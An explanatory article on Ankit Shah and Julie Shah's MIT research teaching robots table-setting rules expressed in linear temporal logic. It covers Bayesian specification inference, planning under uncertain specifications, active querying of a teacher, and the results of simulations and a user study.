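# Ankit Shah and Julie Shah on interactive robot training for non-Markov tasks

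## Learning the rules of a task from demonstrations alone, 2018 to 2019

Interactive robot training is a way of teaching a robot a task with several steps, such as setting a table or clearing a desk, without writing code. The teacher performs the task a few times, then the robot tries it and the teacher judges whether each attempt was acceptable. Shah and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, developed this method for tasks in which the order of the steps matters. Ankit Shah was then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Julie Shah led the Interactive Robotics Group there. They built on two earlier projects, from 2018 and 2019, in which the robot learned only from demonstrations. A demonstration is an execution (one complete run of the task) by the teacher, and the robot treats every demonstration as acceptable.

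All this work uses setting a dinner table as its running example. Suppose a robot watches someone set the table three times. Each time, the person places the dinner plate, then the small plate, then the bowl, because the three form a stack. The person also places the fork before the spoon each time, but only out of a habit of working from left to right. The robot can tell where each piece ended up and in what order the pieces were placed, but not which of these regularities the teacher cares about. Placing the bowl before the plates would make the stack wrong, while the order of the fork and spoon doesn't matter. The three demonstrations fit equally well whether or not the fork has to come first.

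The robot needs the specification, which is the set of rules that decide whether a way of doing the task is acceptable. In the MIT version of the task, the person also had to keep both wrists away from a centerpiece, and a photograph of the finished table would not show whether they had. Tasks like this are non-Markov, meaning that success depends on the history of what happened and not only on the current state. Most research on learning from demonstrations instead modelled the task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, and looked for a reward function or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) within that model.

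### A language for rules about order

The MIT group wrote its specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 as a formal language for statements about sequences. Each execution of a task is recorded as a sequence of moments, and each moment is described by a set of true-or-false statements such as "the fork is in its place". An LTL formula is either true or false of the whole sequence. The specifications for setting the dinner table mostly use three LTL operators.

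"Always" requires a fact to hold at every moment, as in "always, the wrists are clear of the centerpiece." "Eventually" requires it to hold at some moment, as in "eventually, the fork is in its place." "Until" expresses order, as in "the bowl is not in its place until the dinner plate is." In LTL, an "until" statement also fails if the awaited event never happens, so the last example also requires the dinner plate to be put in its place at some point.

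LTL formulas are unambiguous, unlike ordinary language, but few people who want a robot to set a table could write a correct one. The obvious alternative is to have them demonstrate the task and have a program infer the formula.

### From demonstrations to a belief

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues presented Bayesian specification inference, a method for learning a task's rules from demonstrations, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. The method outputs a belief, which is a probability distribution over candidate formulas. Shah points out on the project's web page, *Bayesian Specification Inference*, that several formulas usually explain the same demonstrations equally well, which a single answer would hide.

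The space of all LTL formulas is far too large to search, so the method considers only formulas that fit a template with three parts joined by "and". The global part lists things that must always hold. The eventual part lists the subtasks to complete, each with a condition attached (if this meal calls for a soup bowl, the bowl must eventually be in place). The ordering part lists pairs of subtasks in which one must come before the other. Learning a specification then means picking the right subset of rules for each part. The researchers supply the facts, such as "the fork is in its place", and a way to detect them, so the robot does not have to discover what they mean.

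Bayes' theorem takes over from there. Before seeing any data, each candidate formula gets a prior probability. Each possible global or eventual rule enters a formula with probability 0.8, and a small random program generates the ordering rules. Shah and colleagues tried three such programs:

- Prior 1 puts all the subtasks into one fixed sequence.
- Prior 2 shuffles the subtasks and cuts the line at random points, so that order matters within each piece of the line but not between pieces.
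- Prior 3 grows branching trees, in which a subtask must precede everything below it, and it leans toward longer chains.

Even with prior 1, eight table pieces and one centerpiece rule allow more than 20 million formulas. The program therefore approximates the posterior, the probability distribution over formulas given the demonstrations, by drawing 10,000 samples from it.

Knowing nothing about how people move around a table, Shah and colleagues base the likelihood on the risky assumption that every combination of true and false clauses in a formula is equally likely. A formula with N clauses has 2^N such combinations, and only the one with every clause true satisfies it. A run would then satisfy the formula by accident only once in 2^N times, so a demonstration that satisfies a long formula is strong evidence for it, and they give the formula a likelihood proportional to 2^N. This follows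 what the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called the size principle, which favors the more restrictive of two hypotheses that both fit the data.

The principle can strongly favor a formula that includes a spurious rule. The true rules for setting the dinner table have twelve clauses: one for the centerpiece, eight for the pieces, and three for the stack (dinner plate before small plate, small plate before bowl, and dinner plate before bowl, because the model also counts indirect orderings). Adding "fork before spoon" makes thirteen. Each demonstration in which the fork happens to go first doubles the odds in favor of the thirteen-clause formula, so ten such demonstrations multiply them by 1,024. To counter this, Shah and colleagues penalized formulas that a demonstration breaks, setting the penalty so that one failure would cancel the support of four successes. The model should therefore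 reject a spurious rule quickly, provided that a demonstration breaks it.

In a simulated test where an agent had to visit four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats, the model was better at recovering the complete specification with the size principle than with a likelihood that gave equal credit to every formula that fit. The equal-credit likelihood shifted the posterior toward short formulas that were true of all the demonstrations but ruled out very little. An earlier algorithm, TempLogIn, needs bad examples as well as good ones. It found none of the relevant rules when limited to three clauses, and with five it had not finished after 24 hours.

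In the dinner-table test, six participants gave a total of 71 demonstrations, according to Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, a longer account of the same work. The participants laid out up to eight pieces (two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug) while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and their wrists. Shah and Shah (2018) report in *Interactive Robot Training for Temporal Tasks* that the true formula was among the five most likely with as few as 30 demonstrations, and was the most likely with all 71.

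That summary fits prior 2. With prior 3 and all 71 demonstrations, the most likely formula contained one extra rule, that the fork must precede the spoon. Most demonstrators had followed this order out of habit, and it became a requirement even though four demonstrations broke it. A mistake like this barely lowers similarity, the measure used throughout this line of work, which divides the number of clauses that two formulas share by the number that appear in either, and averages the result over the belief. A formula with all twelve true clauses and one spurious clause scores 12/13, or about 0.92. Shah and colleagues describe such extra orderings as over-constraining the problem without causing incorrect behavior, which is fair if the only question is whether the table ends up set correctly.

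Thirty demonstrations is also a lot to ask of anyone at home, and it still left the true formula short of first place.

### What it means to satisfy a belief

A robot laying a table has to act even if it is uncertain about the task's specification. An execution either satisfies a single formula or doesn't, but it is not obvious what it means to satisfy a probability distribution over 25 formulas. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) introduced a framework called PUnS, which proposed four possible definitions and a way to plan with any of them.

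In one of their examples, an agent can move between the corners of a small map. All the candidate formulas forbid one corner. They differ over whether the agent must go to corner A (probability 0.4), corner B (0.25) or corner C (0.35). The agent is free to visit all three.

| Criterion | What the agent tries to do | Corners it always visits |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the single most probable formula | A |
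| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities | A, B and C |
| Minimum regret | Satisfy as much of the belief as possible, with each formula weighted by its probability | A, B and C |
| Chance constrained, with a 30 percent risk limit | Drop the least probable formulas as far as the limit allows, then proceed as in minimum regret | A and C |

Maximum coverage and minimum regret can lead to different behavior when the formulas conflict. In another example, two formulas with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a corner that a third formula, with probability 0.8, requires. Under maximum coverage, the agent avoids the corner because doing so satisfies two formulas instead of one. Under minimum regret, each satisfied formula adds its probability to the score and each violated formula subtracts it. Visiting the corner scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and avoiding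 it scores at best −0.6, so the agent visits it.

The choice of criterion depends on where the formulas came from. If several experts each contributed one, Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage. For formulas inferred from demonstrations, they consider minimum regret the natural choice, and they used it for the table-setting task. The most-likely and chance-constrained criteria require less computation when a few formulas account for nearly all the probability.

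When planning, the robot must still account for what has already happened. After every step, it rewrites each formula to include only what remains to be done. Once the dinner plate is down, "no bowl until the dinner plate" is satisfied and drops out. If the bowl goes down first, the formula becomes false and stays false. A robot that tracks these rewritten formulas doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. For the dinner table, the 25 formulas could be in 3,025 different joint conditions, and the eight pieces, each either placed or not, give 256 states of the table. Together they make 774,400 combined states, and in that larger space the problem is Markov again. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward, can then solve it. The reward arrives only at the end, when every formula has been settled.

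Shah and colleagues used the belief learned from 30 demonstrations because it was their most uncertain one. Its similarity to the true specification was 0.85, and the true formula ranked fourth, so a robot that followed only the top-ranked formula would have had the wrong one. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), a workshop poster on the same study, gives the true formula's rank as third. Under minimum regret, the robot arm never tried to break an ordering rule in its test runs. When a piece was hidden from view, the arm placed the others first and returned to the hidden one when it reappeared.

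In *Training Autonomous Agents Like Apprentices*, a later research statement, Shah estimates the error rate at about 0.01 percent, or one failure in 10,000. The MIT News article *Showing robots how to do your chores* gives a higher rate of six mistakes in 20,000 simulated tries, or 0.03 percent. Ankit Shah told MIT News that the robot was "essentially hedging its bets in terms of what's intended in a task".

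### The price of hedging

The approach has a low error rate because a robot that satisfies every formula in its belief also satisfies the true one, whatever its rank, as long as the belief includes it. For the same reason, the robot also follows every unnecessary rule in its belief, which is the approach's main weakness. Counting errors does not reveal this weakness, because laying the fork before the spoon is unnecessary but never a mistake.

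Shah and Shah illustrate the problem with two candidate formulas. Both forbid the fork and require the bowl. The stricter one adds that the bowl can't be placed until the plate has been, and "until" here also makes the plate mandatory. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, while placing only the bowl satisfies the looser one. Suppose the robot assigns the looser formula a probability of 98 percent. Under minimum regret, plate and bowl together score 1, and the bowl alone scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so the robot places the plate. It would do so if the stricter formula had any probability above zero, because an execution that satisfies every formula always gets the top score. If the teacher wanted only a bowl, the robot has given up a valid way of doing the task and will always put out an unwanted plate.

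The size principle favors the more restrictive formula when the robot learns, and minimum regret favors it again when the robot acts. Despite this bias toward strictness, the robot still set the table in several different sequences, according to Shah's research statement. But an over-constrained policy, one that obeys rules the teacher never intended, can still look flawless in testing.

More demonstrations help the robot discard an unnecessary rule only if one of them happens to break it. A teacher who always puts the plate down first will never show that the bowl can be placed without it, and has no reason to think the robot is unsure about this. The robot can detect the uncertainty because its own belief is split between the two possibilities. In the 2020 work, the robot used that uncertainty to decide to place the bowl by itself and ask whether that was acceptable.

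## How the robot chooses what to ask

In Shah and Shah's 2020 framework, the teacher starts by performing the task twice. Two demonstrations can't settle a specification, but they give the robot a first belief, and from then on it alternates between asking and learning. Each round goes like this:

1. The robot compiles all the candidate formulas in its belief into one state machine, which tracks how an execution stands under every formula at once.
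2. It searches the machine's end states for the one whose acceptability is most uncertain.
3. It sets up a reward for reaching that end state and uses reinforcement learning to find a way there.
4. It performs the resulting execution in front of the teacher. This is the query.
5. The teacher judges the execution acceptable or unacceptable, and the robot updates its belief.

When no teacher is there to judge it, the robot plans with the same belief and machine, but it tries to do the task properly, using the minimum-regret criterion.

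### Learning from a rejection

The 2018 inference method dealt only with acceptable executions. The teacher may judge a query unacceptable, so the robot also needs a likelihood for unacceptable executions, which it gets from the same counting argument. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and all but one violate it, so an execution violates the formula by accident with probability (2^N − 1)/2^N. If a formula agrees with the teacher's assessment, its weight is one divided by the probability of agreeing by accident; otherwise, its weight is a small constant, ε.

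| Teacher's assessment | Weight if the execution satisfies the formula | Weight if the execution violates the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 2^N | ε |
| Unacceptable | ε | 2^N/(2^N − 1) |

If the teacher accepts an execution that satisfies both a twelve-clause formula and a thirteen-clause one, the longer formula gets twice the weight, as it would after a demonstration. If the teacher rejects an execution that violates both, the weights are about 1.0002 and 1.0001, so a rejection has almost no bearing on how long the formula should be. It counts against the formulas that the execution satisfied, which were too permissive. Shah and colleagues used the same likelihood to learn from an expert's verdicts on simulated air-combat exercises.

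An acceptance is evidence against every formula that contains a rule the execution broke. Demonstrations could not provide this evidence in the plate-and-bowl case, because the teacher never left out the plate.

### One machine for all the candidates

That case is the worked example in the 2020 paper. Formula 2, with probability 0.7, is the looser one: no fork, and a bowl. Formula 1, with probability 0.3, adds that the plate must come before the bowl, so any execution that satisfies formula 1 also satisfies formula 2. (The November 2020 revision, which Shah and Shah wrote with Samir Wadhwania, prints this implication backwards. The March version has it right.)

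The state machine is a reward machine, meaning a finite set of states with rules for moving between them and a reward that depends on the state. For formula 1 alone it has four states:

- The plate and the bowl are both still to come.
- The plate is down and the bowl is still to come.
- Everything required has happened, and only the ban on the fork remains.
- The formula is violated.

Formula 2 does not involve the plate, so it needs only three states. Pairing each of these with each state of formula 1 gives twelve combinations, but Shah, Li and Shah (2019) point out in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* that an execution can reach only five of them. For instance, no execution can satisfy formula 1 and violate formula 2. Their program starts at the initial state and works outward, so it never builds the unreachable combinations. In the worst case, the machine still grows exponentially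 with the number of formulas, but formulas inferred from the same demonstrations tend to overlap, which limits the growth in practice.

Three of the five states are end states:

| What the robot does | Formula 1 (0.3) | Formula 2 (0.7) | Minimum-regret reward | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the plate, then the bowl | Satisfied | Satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Places the bowl with no plate down | Violated | Satisfied | 0.4 | 0.7 |
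| Places the fork | Violated | Violated | −1 | 0 |

The last two columns contain the same information. If R is the minimum-regret reward of an end state, the robot estimates the probability that the teacher will accept the execution as (1 + R)/2. When performing the task, the robot chooses the end state with the highest reward, which also has the highest probability of acceptance. For a query, the best probability is the one closest to 0.5, so the robot chooses the end state with the reward closest to 0. Here that reward is 0.4, which gives a 70 percent chance of acceptance. This is not an even split, but the robot would learn nothing about which formula is right from the other two end states.

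The robot then replaces the machine's rewards and leaves the rest of the planning problem unchanged. The chosen end state is worth 1, the states on any path to it are worth 0, and every other state is worth −1. In the example, the robot receives −1 if it puts the plate down immediately, because the rest of the execution can no longer satisfy one formula and violate the other.

Shah and Shah find a policy with tabular Q-learning, which keeps an estimated long-run value for every action in every state and adjusts the estimate after each try. Shah and colleagues had already sped this up in their 2019 planning work. The machine's moves are deterministic, so when the robot tries an action, the program can work out what that action would have done from every other state of the machine and update all those estimates together. They found that an agent trained this way learned faster and varied less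 between training runs.

### After the answer

The robot places the bowl, leaves the plate and the fork where they are, and waits for the verdict. How much the verdict changes its belief depends on ε. This example uses an illustrative value of 0.01.

If the teacher accepts the execution, formula 2, which has two clauses, rises in weight from 0.7 to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, while formula 1 falls from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003. The odds are then about 933 to 1 in favor of formula 2. If the teacher rejects it, formula 1, which has three clauses, rises to 0.3 × 8/7, or about 0.343, while formula 2 falls to 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. The odds are then about 49 to 1 in favor of formula 1. Either answer nearly settles which formula is correct, whereas any number of plate-first demonstrations would have left the question open or, because of the size principle, favored the wrong formula.

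A change in the robot's belief doesn't always change its behavior. Under minimum regret, the robot will keep laying a plate nobody asked for until formula 1 is gone from the belief entirely. This can happen in practice because the program represents the belief with a limited number of samples, and a formula with a small enough probability won't appear among them. The query therefore changes the robot's behavior only if the penalty for a broken rule is severe enough to remove that rule from the belief.

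The robot also has no built-in rule for when to stop asking. As long as formula 1 remains possible, the end state with the reward closest to 0 is still the bowl alone, so the robot would ask the same thing again. Shah and Shah fix the number of queries in advance.

### Why ask about the least certain execution

The rule for choosing queries is a form of uncertainty sampling, which comes from text classification. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale had a program select newswire stories whose classification was uncertain, and a person then labeled them. On their task, this cut the number of stories that people had to label by a factor of up to 500.

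Uncertainty about an answer is not always a sign that the answer will be useful. A coin toss is as uncertain as anything can be, and the result teaches nothing about table-setting. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, write the expected information from a question as a difference between two quantities:

information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

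H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. The first term is the learner's current uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. For a fair coin toss, both terms are one bit, so the difference is zero.

In the MIT framework the second term is zero, because an execution either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so the two together determine the teacher's answer. The information in a query is then the entropy of the answer. For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability of acceptance is 0.5, and it falls evenly on both sides. The execution with a probability closest to 0.5 is therefore also the most informative. In the example, asking about the end state with the bowl alone gives about 0.88 bits, which is all the uncertainty between the two formulas. Asking about either of the other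 two end states gives no information.

The match is only approximate once the robot starts learning from the answers. The robot chooses a query as if each formula fully determines the answer, but it updates its belief using the weights in the first table, with ε for disagreement and a bonus for length. Under those weights, even a fully predictable answer can shift the belief. In *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) later compared several measures of how useful a query is.

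The method also resembles query by committee, in which several models vote and the learner asks about the cases where they disagree most. *The Advantage of Cross Entropy over Entropy in Iterative Information Gathering* (2014) notes that uncertainty sampling normally trains a single model. Shah and Shah's robot has a committee of formulas and weights each formula's vote by that formula's probability.

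Like most such methods, this one is greedy, meaning that the robot picks the best next query instead of planning a whole series. Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that choosing greedily can come close to the best result.

### Comparing two trajectories instead

Robots asked people questions before 2020, but usually of a different kind. In work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, the robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. It uses the answers to learn a reward function, typically a weighted sum of features of the movement such as speed or distance from obstacles. Each answer narrows down the weights. Sadigh's method, called volume removal, picks the pair of trajectories expected to eliminate the most candidate weights.

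Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found that volume removal gives its top score to a choice between two identical trajectories, where the person can only guess. Even when the options differ, they may be too similar to judge. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might offer 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second. Bıyık and colleagues instead chose questions by expected information, subtracting the person's own uncertainty as Houlsby and colleagues did, so the robot favors questions people can answer with confidence. They also worked out that the robot should stop when even the best remaining question isn't worth the burden of asking it.

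Volume removal's flaw can't arise in the table-setting framework as long as the framework's assumptions hold. If all the formulas agree on an execution, its acceptance probability is 0 or 1, so the robot ranks it last. The person's task is also simpler, since answering "is this acceptable?" requires no comparison. However, Shah and Shah model a person who is always right, while Bıyık and colleagues model one who sometimes picks the worse option, and does so more often when the two options are closer in value.

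DemPref, a method developed outside MIT and described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), also starts with demonstrations and then switches to questions. It asks preference questions to learn a reward function. Shah and Shah's framework differs in the kind of task it handles. They describe earlier work on robots that ask questions as largely confined to Markov decision processes, where the designers know in advance which state the robot has to track. In their framework, the robot has to build part of the state from the formulas it is still considering.

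### The strategies it competed against

In Shah and Shah's method, Active, the robot sees two demonstrations and then makes queries chosen as above. They compared it with Random, which also starts from two demonstrations but picks each action of the query uniformly from those available, to test whether the choice of query matters. They also compared it with Batch, in which the teacher gives only demonstrations, to test whether asking matters at all. All three methods get the same total number of executions, so two demonstrations and three queries under Active are compared with five demonstrations under Batch.

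The fork, bowl and plate example gives an idea of how often Random asks a useful question. Suppose the robot picks objects at random and stops once both formulas are settled. A third of the time, it starts with the bowl and so asks the useful question. Half the time, it places the fork, which both formulas forbid. In the remaining sixth of cases, it places the plate and then the bowl, which the teacher would accept under either formula.

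A fourth strategy, Base, appears only in the pilot paper by Shah and Shah. It generates a query by modifying the most likely formula and ignores the rest of the belief. In the same example, the most likely formula is "no fork, and a bowl", and the obvious ways to modify it are to allow the fork or to drop the bowl. The teacher would reject the resulting execution under both formulas, so the answer wouldn't help the robot choose between them. The robot needs to ask about the plate, which the most likely formula doesn't include.

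### What the method takes for granted

The robot still depends on the facts and the formula template that the researchers supply. If the teacher rejects an execution because the robot banged the bowl down, the robot has no fact for that and will attribute the rejection to a rule about plates or forks. The template also restricts what the robot can learn, since "either the fork or the spoon" doesn't fit it unless a programmer supplies that as a fact.

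A subtler limit is that the robot can only ask about differences among the formulas already in its belief. Suppose the teacher wants both a plate and a bowl, in any order. The template can express this, but neither formula in the example does. The robot places the bowl alone, the teacher rejects it because there's no plate, and the robot becomes about 98 percent sure that the plate must come first. It would have learned more by placing the bowl and then the plate, which the teacher would have accepted. But the two executions are the same query in its reward machine, since both end with formula 1 violated and formula 2 satisfied.

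Shah and Shah assume that the teacher's every assessment is correct. If a teacher whose true specification is formula 2 rejects the lone bowl by mistake, the odds swing to 49 to 1 for the wrong formula. Asking again and getting the right answer would bring them back to about 8 to 1 for formula 2, whatever the value of ε, provided formula 2 is still among the samples. But the robot would have used two queries on one question, and it has no reason to suspect an error. Mistakes also undermine the rule for choosing queries. Naghshvar, Javidi and Chaudhuri (2013), in *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning*, showed that when labels can be wrong, strategies built on splitting the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible are in general suboptimal, even when adapted to noise. Houlsby and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a learner that chooses questions only by its uncertainty about the answer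 keeps returning to those whose answers are inherently noisy.

The assumption that looks hardest to defend is the likelihood's use of the size principle for queries. This objection is an inference from the formulas, not a finding of the MIT papers. The size principle assumes that examples are drawn from the acceptable executions, which psychologists of concept learning call strong sampling. If a teacher lays the fork before the spoon in all ten demonstrations, that would be unlikely unless the order mattered, so the stricter formula deserves more weight. But the robot chooses the execution in a query and the teacher only labels it, which is weak sampling. If the fork went down first, that is because the robot put it there, and the teacher's "acceptable" gives no reason to think that the fork had to go first.

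The 2020 likelihood still gives the stricter formula extra credit. For example, the execution that Shah and Shah call uninformative, plate then bowl, satisfies both formulas and the teacher accepts it, so the belief should not change. But under the weights in the first table, formula 1 gets 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and formula 2 gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, which raises the probability of the stricter formula from 0.30 to 0.46. After a second such query it reaches 0.63, and the robot's leading hypothesis becomes that the plate is compulsory, even though the robot could have predicted both answers.

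Active avoids the worst of this by choosing executions on which the formulas disagree. But a query that tests one rule will happen to obey others, and each acceptance doubles the odds of every unnecessary rule the robot followed. Keeping the size bonus for demonstrations and dropping it for queries would fix this. Queries could use the equal-credit likelihood that Shah and colleagues tried on demonstrations, which gives a weight of 1 − ε to every formula that agrees with the assessment and ε to every formula that doesn't. With ε again at 0.01, plate then bowl would leave the belief at 0.3 and 0.7, and the lone bowl would still be decisive, with odds of 231 to 1 if accepted and about 42 to 1 if rejected.

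## Simulations and the first user study, early 2020

Shah and Shah compared Active, in which the robot asks questions, with other methods, first using simulated teachers and then people. Active performed best in the simulations but not with people.

In their pilot, Shah and Shah compared Active, Random, Base and Batch in 200 simulated trials. In each trial, the program picked a true formula at random and generated demonstrations that satisfied it. A simulated teacher with access to the formula judged the queries. Shah and Shah scored each final belief on its similarity to the true formula and on its entropy, which is low when the robot has nearly settled on one formula, right or wrong. Batch and Active ended with the lowest entropy, and Active scored higher than Batch on similarity.

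The main simulation left out Base and varied the number of queries. It reused the map from the 2018 work, in which an agent visits waypoints and avoids threats, with up to five of each. The agent could head for any of the ten, including the threats. Shah and Shah ran 200 simulations for each number of queries from one to six, with a new true formula each time. Within a run, all three protocols started with the same two demonstrations.

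Entropy fell under all three protocols as the robot saw more executions. It fell more slowly under Random, since a string of random actions usually teaches the robot less than a correct demonstration or a well-chosen query. The robot was about equally confident under Batch and Active in the end, but median similarity was highest under Active. Active's lead grew with the number of executions, and its results varied less from run to run. In his research statement, Shah writes that a robot using Active identified the true formula with almost complete certainty after eight executions in simulation, while a robot that learned only from demonstrations struggled to do as well with 50.

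The simulations favored methods that query the teacher, because the simulated teacher judged every query correctly. They also favored the robot in general, because the true formulas came from the priors developed for its own inference method. An unsuitable prior is therefore unlikely to explain Batch's mistakes.

### How Batch became confident and wrong

Shah and Shah suggest that Batch suffers from a kind of confirmation bias. If the demonstrations are all alike, the robot gives a high probability to an over-constrained formula that they happen to satisfy.

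In the fork, bowl and plate example, formula 2 (no fork, and a bowl) starts with a probability of 0.70. Formula 1, which adds that the plate must come before the bowl, starts with 0.30. If formula 2 is true but the teacher puts the plate down first every time, each demonstration doubles the odds of formula 1, the longer of the two.

| Further plate-first demonstrations | Probability of formula 1 (wrong) | Entropy of the belief, in bits | Similarity to formula 2 (true) |
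|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

At first the robot becomes less certain, because the evidence moves it from favoring formula 2 toward an even split. It then becomes steadily more certain of the wrong formula. By the sixth demonstration the entropy has dropped by three quarters, so anyone who looked only at entropy would think the lesson had gone well. The similarity score also somewhat understates the error, since it can't fall below 0.67 when the two formulas share two of their three clauses.

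Shah and colleagues assumed in 2018 that demonstrations are independent, and the 2020 framework keeps that assumption. The doubling would make sense if a teacher who didn't care when the plate was placed put it down first only half the time, since six plate-first demonstrations in a row would then be a 1-in-64 coincidence. But a teacher who lays the plate first out of habit will probably do it the seventh time too, so the repetitions shouldn't each count as separate evidence that the plate has to go first.

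With ε again at the illustrative value of 0.01, a single demonstration of the bowl without the plate would change the odds from 24 to 7 for formula 1, where they stood after three plate-first demonstrations, to about 117 to 1 for formula 2. An accepted query in which the robot placed the bowl alone would have exactly the same effect, because the likelihood treats the two identically. The advantage of Active is that the robot tries the bowl without the plate, which the teacher might never think to do.

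The waypoint map allows many gaps like this. If the true formula doesn't ban a particular threat, the robot can learn this only from an execution that goes there, and a demonstrator that does no more than the formula requires will never go. The robot would be more confident after fifty such demonstrations than after five, but just as wrong.

### Fifteen people and a dinner table

The user study appeared in the March 2020 version of Shah and Shah's paper. Participants had to move a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife from one table to set positions on another. They had to place the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, but could place the fork and knife at any point. They moved one object at a time and couldn't pick it up again after placing it.

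Shah and Shah recruited 18 people, lost three sessions to hardware failures, and analyzed the remaining 15. Every participant taught the robot under all three protocols, with five executions each. The researchers used a Latin square design to rotate the order of the protocols across participants.

The robot's final belief was closer to the true formula under Batch than under Active, with an average similarity of 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.88 to 0.98) compared with 0.86 (0.82 to 0.92), p < 0.01. The intervals overlap, but everyone used every protocol, so the protocols can be compared within each person, which makes a small difference easier to detect. Active did better than Random, so choosing the query helped, although Batch did better than both without any queries.

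Of the study's four hypotheses, this result contradicts H1, which favored Active over Batch. Shah and Shah write that it counts against H2, but that doesn't match their definitions and looks like a slip.

The 0.07 difference between the two protocols is real but not large. The true formula has eight clauses, one for each object and three for the stack. A robot that was certain of those eight plus one spurious clause would score 8/9, or 0.89, so the difference is smaller than the effect of one such clause.

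Participants' overall ratings didn't differ significantly either, averaging 9.06, 9.00 and 8.60 for the three protocols. One would expect this if the robot's remaining errors were mostly unnecessary rules, which nobody can spot by watching it set the table correctly.

The design could have helped Batch, because participants who used Active or Random before Batch had already watched the robot try odd ways of setting the table and may have learned what it tends to be unsure about. Rotating the order spreads this effect across participants but doesn't remove it, because the knowledge is more useful to someone giving five demonstrations than to someone giving two.

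### Why this table suited demonstrations

The simulation had averaged over hundreds of different formulas, whereas the study used only one. Shah and Shah therefore ran another 15 simulated lessons, the same as the number of participants, all with the table-setting formula as the true formula. These simulations gave no reason to expect Batch to do worse than Active. They concluded that the best protocol depends on the temporal structure of the task.

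Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the rules of the task support the same conclusion. Five objects make ten pairs, and the stack fixes the order of three pairs. The other seven all involve the fork or the knife, and for these the robot might infer an order that nobody intended. A demonstration rules out an unintended order by showing the reverse. If a teacher picked at random among the 20 acceptable sequences, two demonstrations would on average show four of the seven pairs in the same order both times. Five demonstrations would show only about one pair in the same order every time.

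Under Active, the robot has only three yes-or-no answers to deal with those four pairs. One accepted query can break several unintended rules at once and so count against all of them. But the robot doesn't know which rules are unintended, so it may use a query to test putting the bowl down before the plates, and the rejection only confirms a rule that the size principle already favored.

The study's task also required all five objects to be on the table. The robot, biased toward strict formulas, was therefore right about all five from the start, and any query that left one out would be rejected. In the fork, bowl and plate example, the robot went wrong because the teacher kept using a plate that wasn't required.

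All this explains why Active lost its advantage. It doesn't fully explain why Batch was significantly better when people did the teaching.

### Teachers who vary on purpose

The participants' comments offer a reason. Several said they deliberately varied their demonstrations to show the robot that certain things didn't matter. But the simulated teacher produced executions that satisfied the formula without taking into account what the robot had already seen.

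On this table, a deliberate teacher can do far better than a random one. Suppose the first demonstration places the fork, knife, dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order, and the second places the dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife and fork. Together they show all seven unconstrained pairs in both orders, which is enough to contradict every unintended ordering rule. Five random demonstrations would typically leave one such rule uncontradicted.

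Comments made after the fact are weak evidence by themselves, but psychologists had already found the same behavior in controlled experiments. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues compared people who were just performing a task with people who were performing it to teach someone else. They illustrate the difference with a lesson on even numbers. Someone who draws even numbers at random, with replacement, is as likely to get {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a helpful teacher picks the second set because a learner who sees the first would probably think the lesson was about the number 2.

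In their first experiment, participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Reaching the goal was enough to show which one it was, but participants who were teaching still tended to choose the route that revealed it early. On the trials that tested this, they took that route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for participants who were only trying to reach the goal.

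The second experiment is closer to setting a table. Participants crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or lost them points. An observer can learn little from an efficient route about the colors it avoids, just as someone who only sees the plate placed first can't tell whether that order is required. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching went out of their way to step on different safe colors. The entropy of the teachers' visits across colors was 0.50, against 0.39 for the others. The teachers also doubled back much more, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10, yet the two groups earned about the same number of points. Varying when the fork goes down also carries no penalty, which may be part of why the participants in the MIT study did it so readily.

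Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers a reward function from behavior. The algorithm learned the true values of the colors better from the people who were teaching, even though it treated every route as an attempt to earn points. The table-setting robot likewise treats each demonstration only as an acceptable execution, yet it benefits from a thoughtful teacher.

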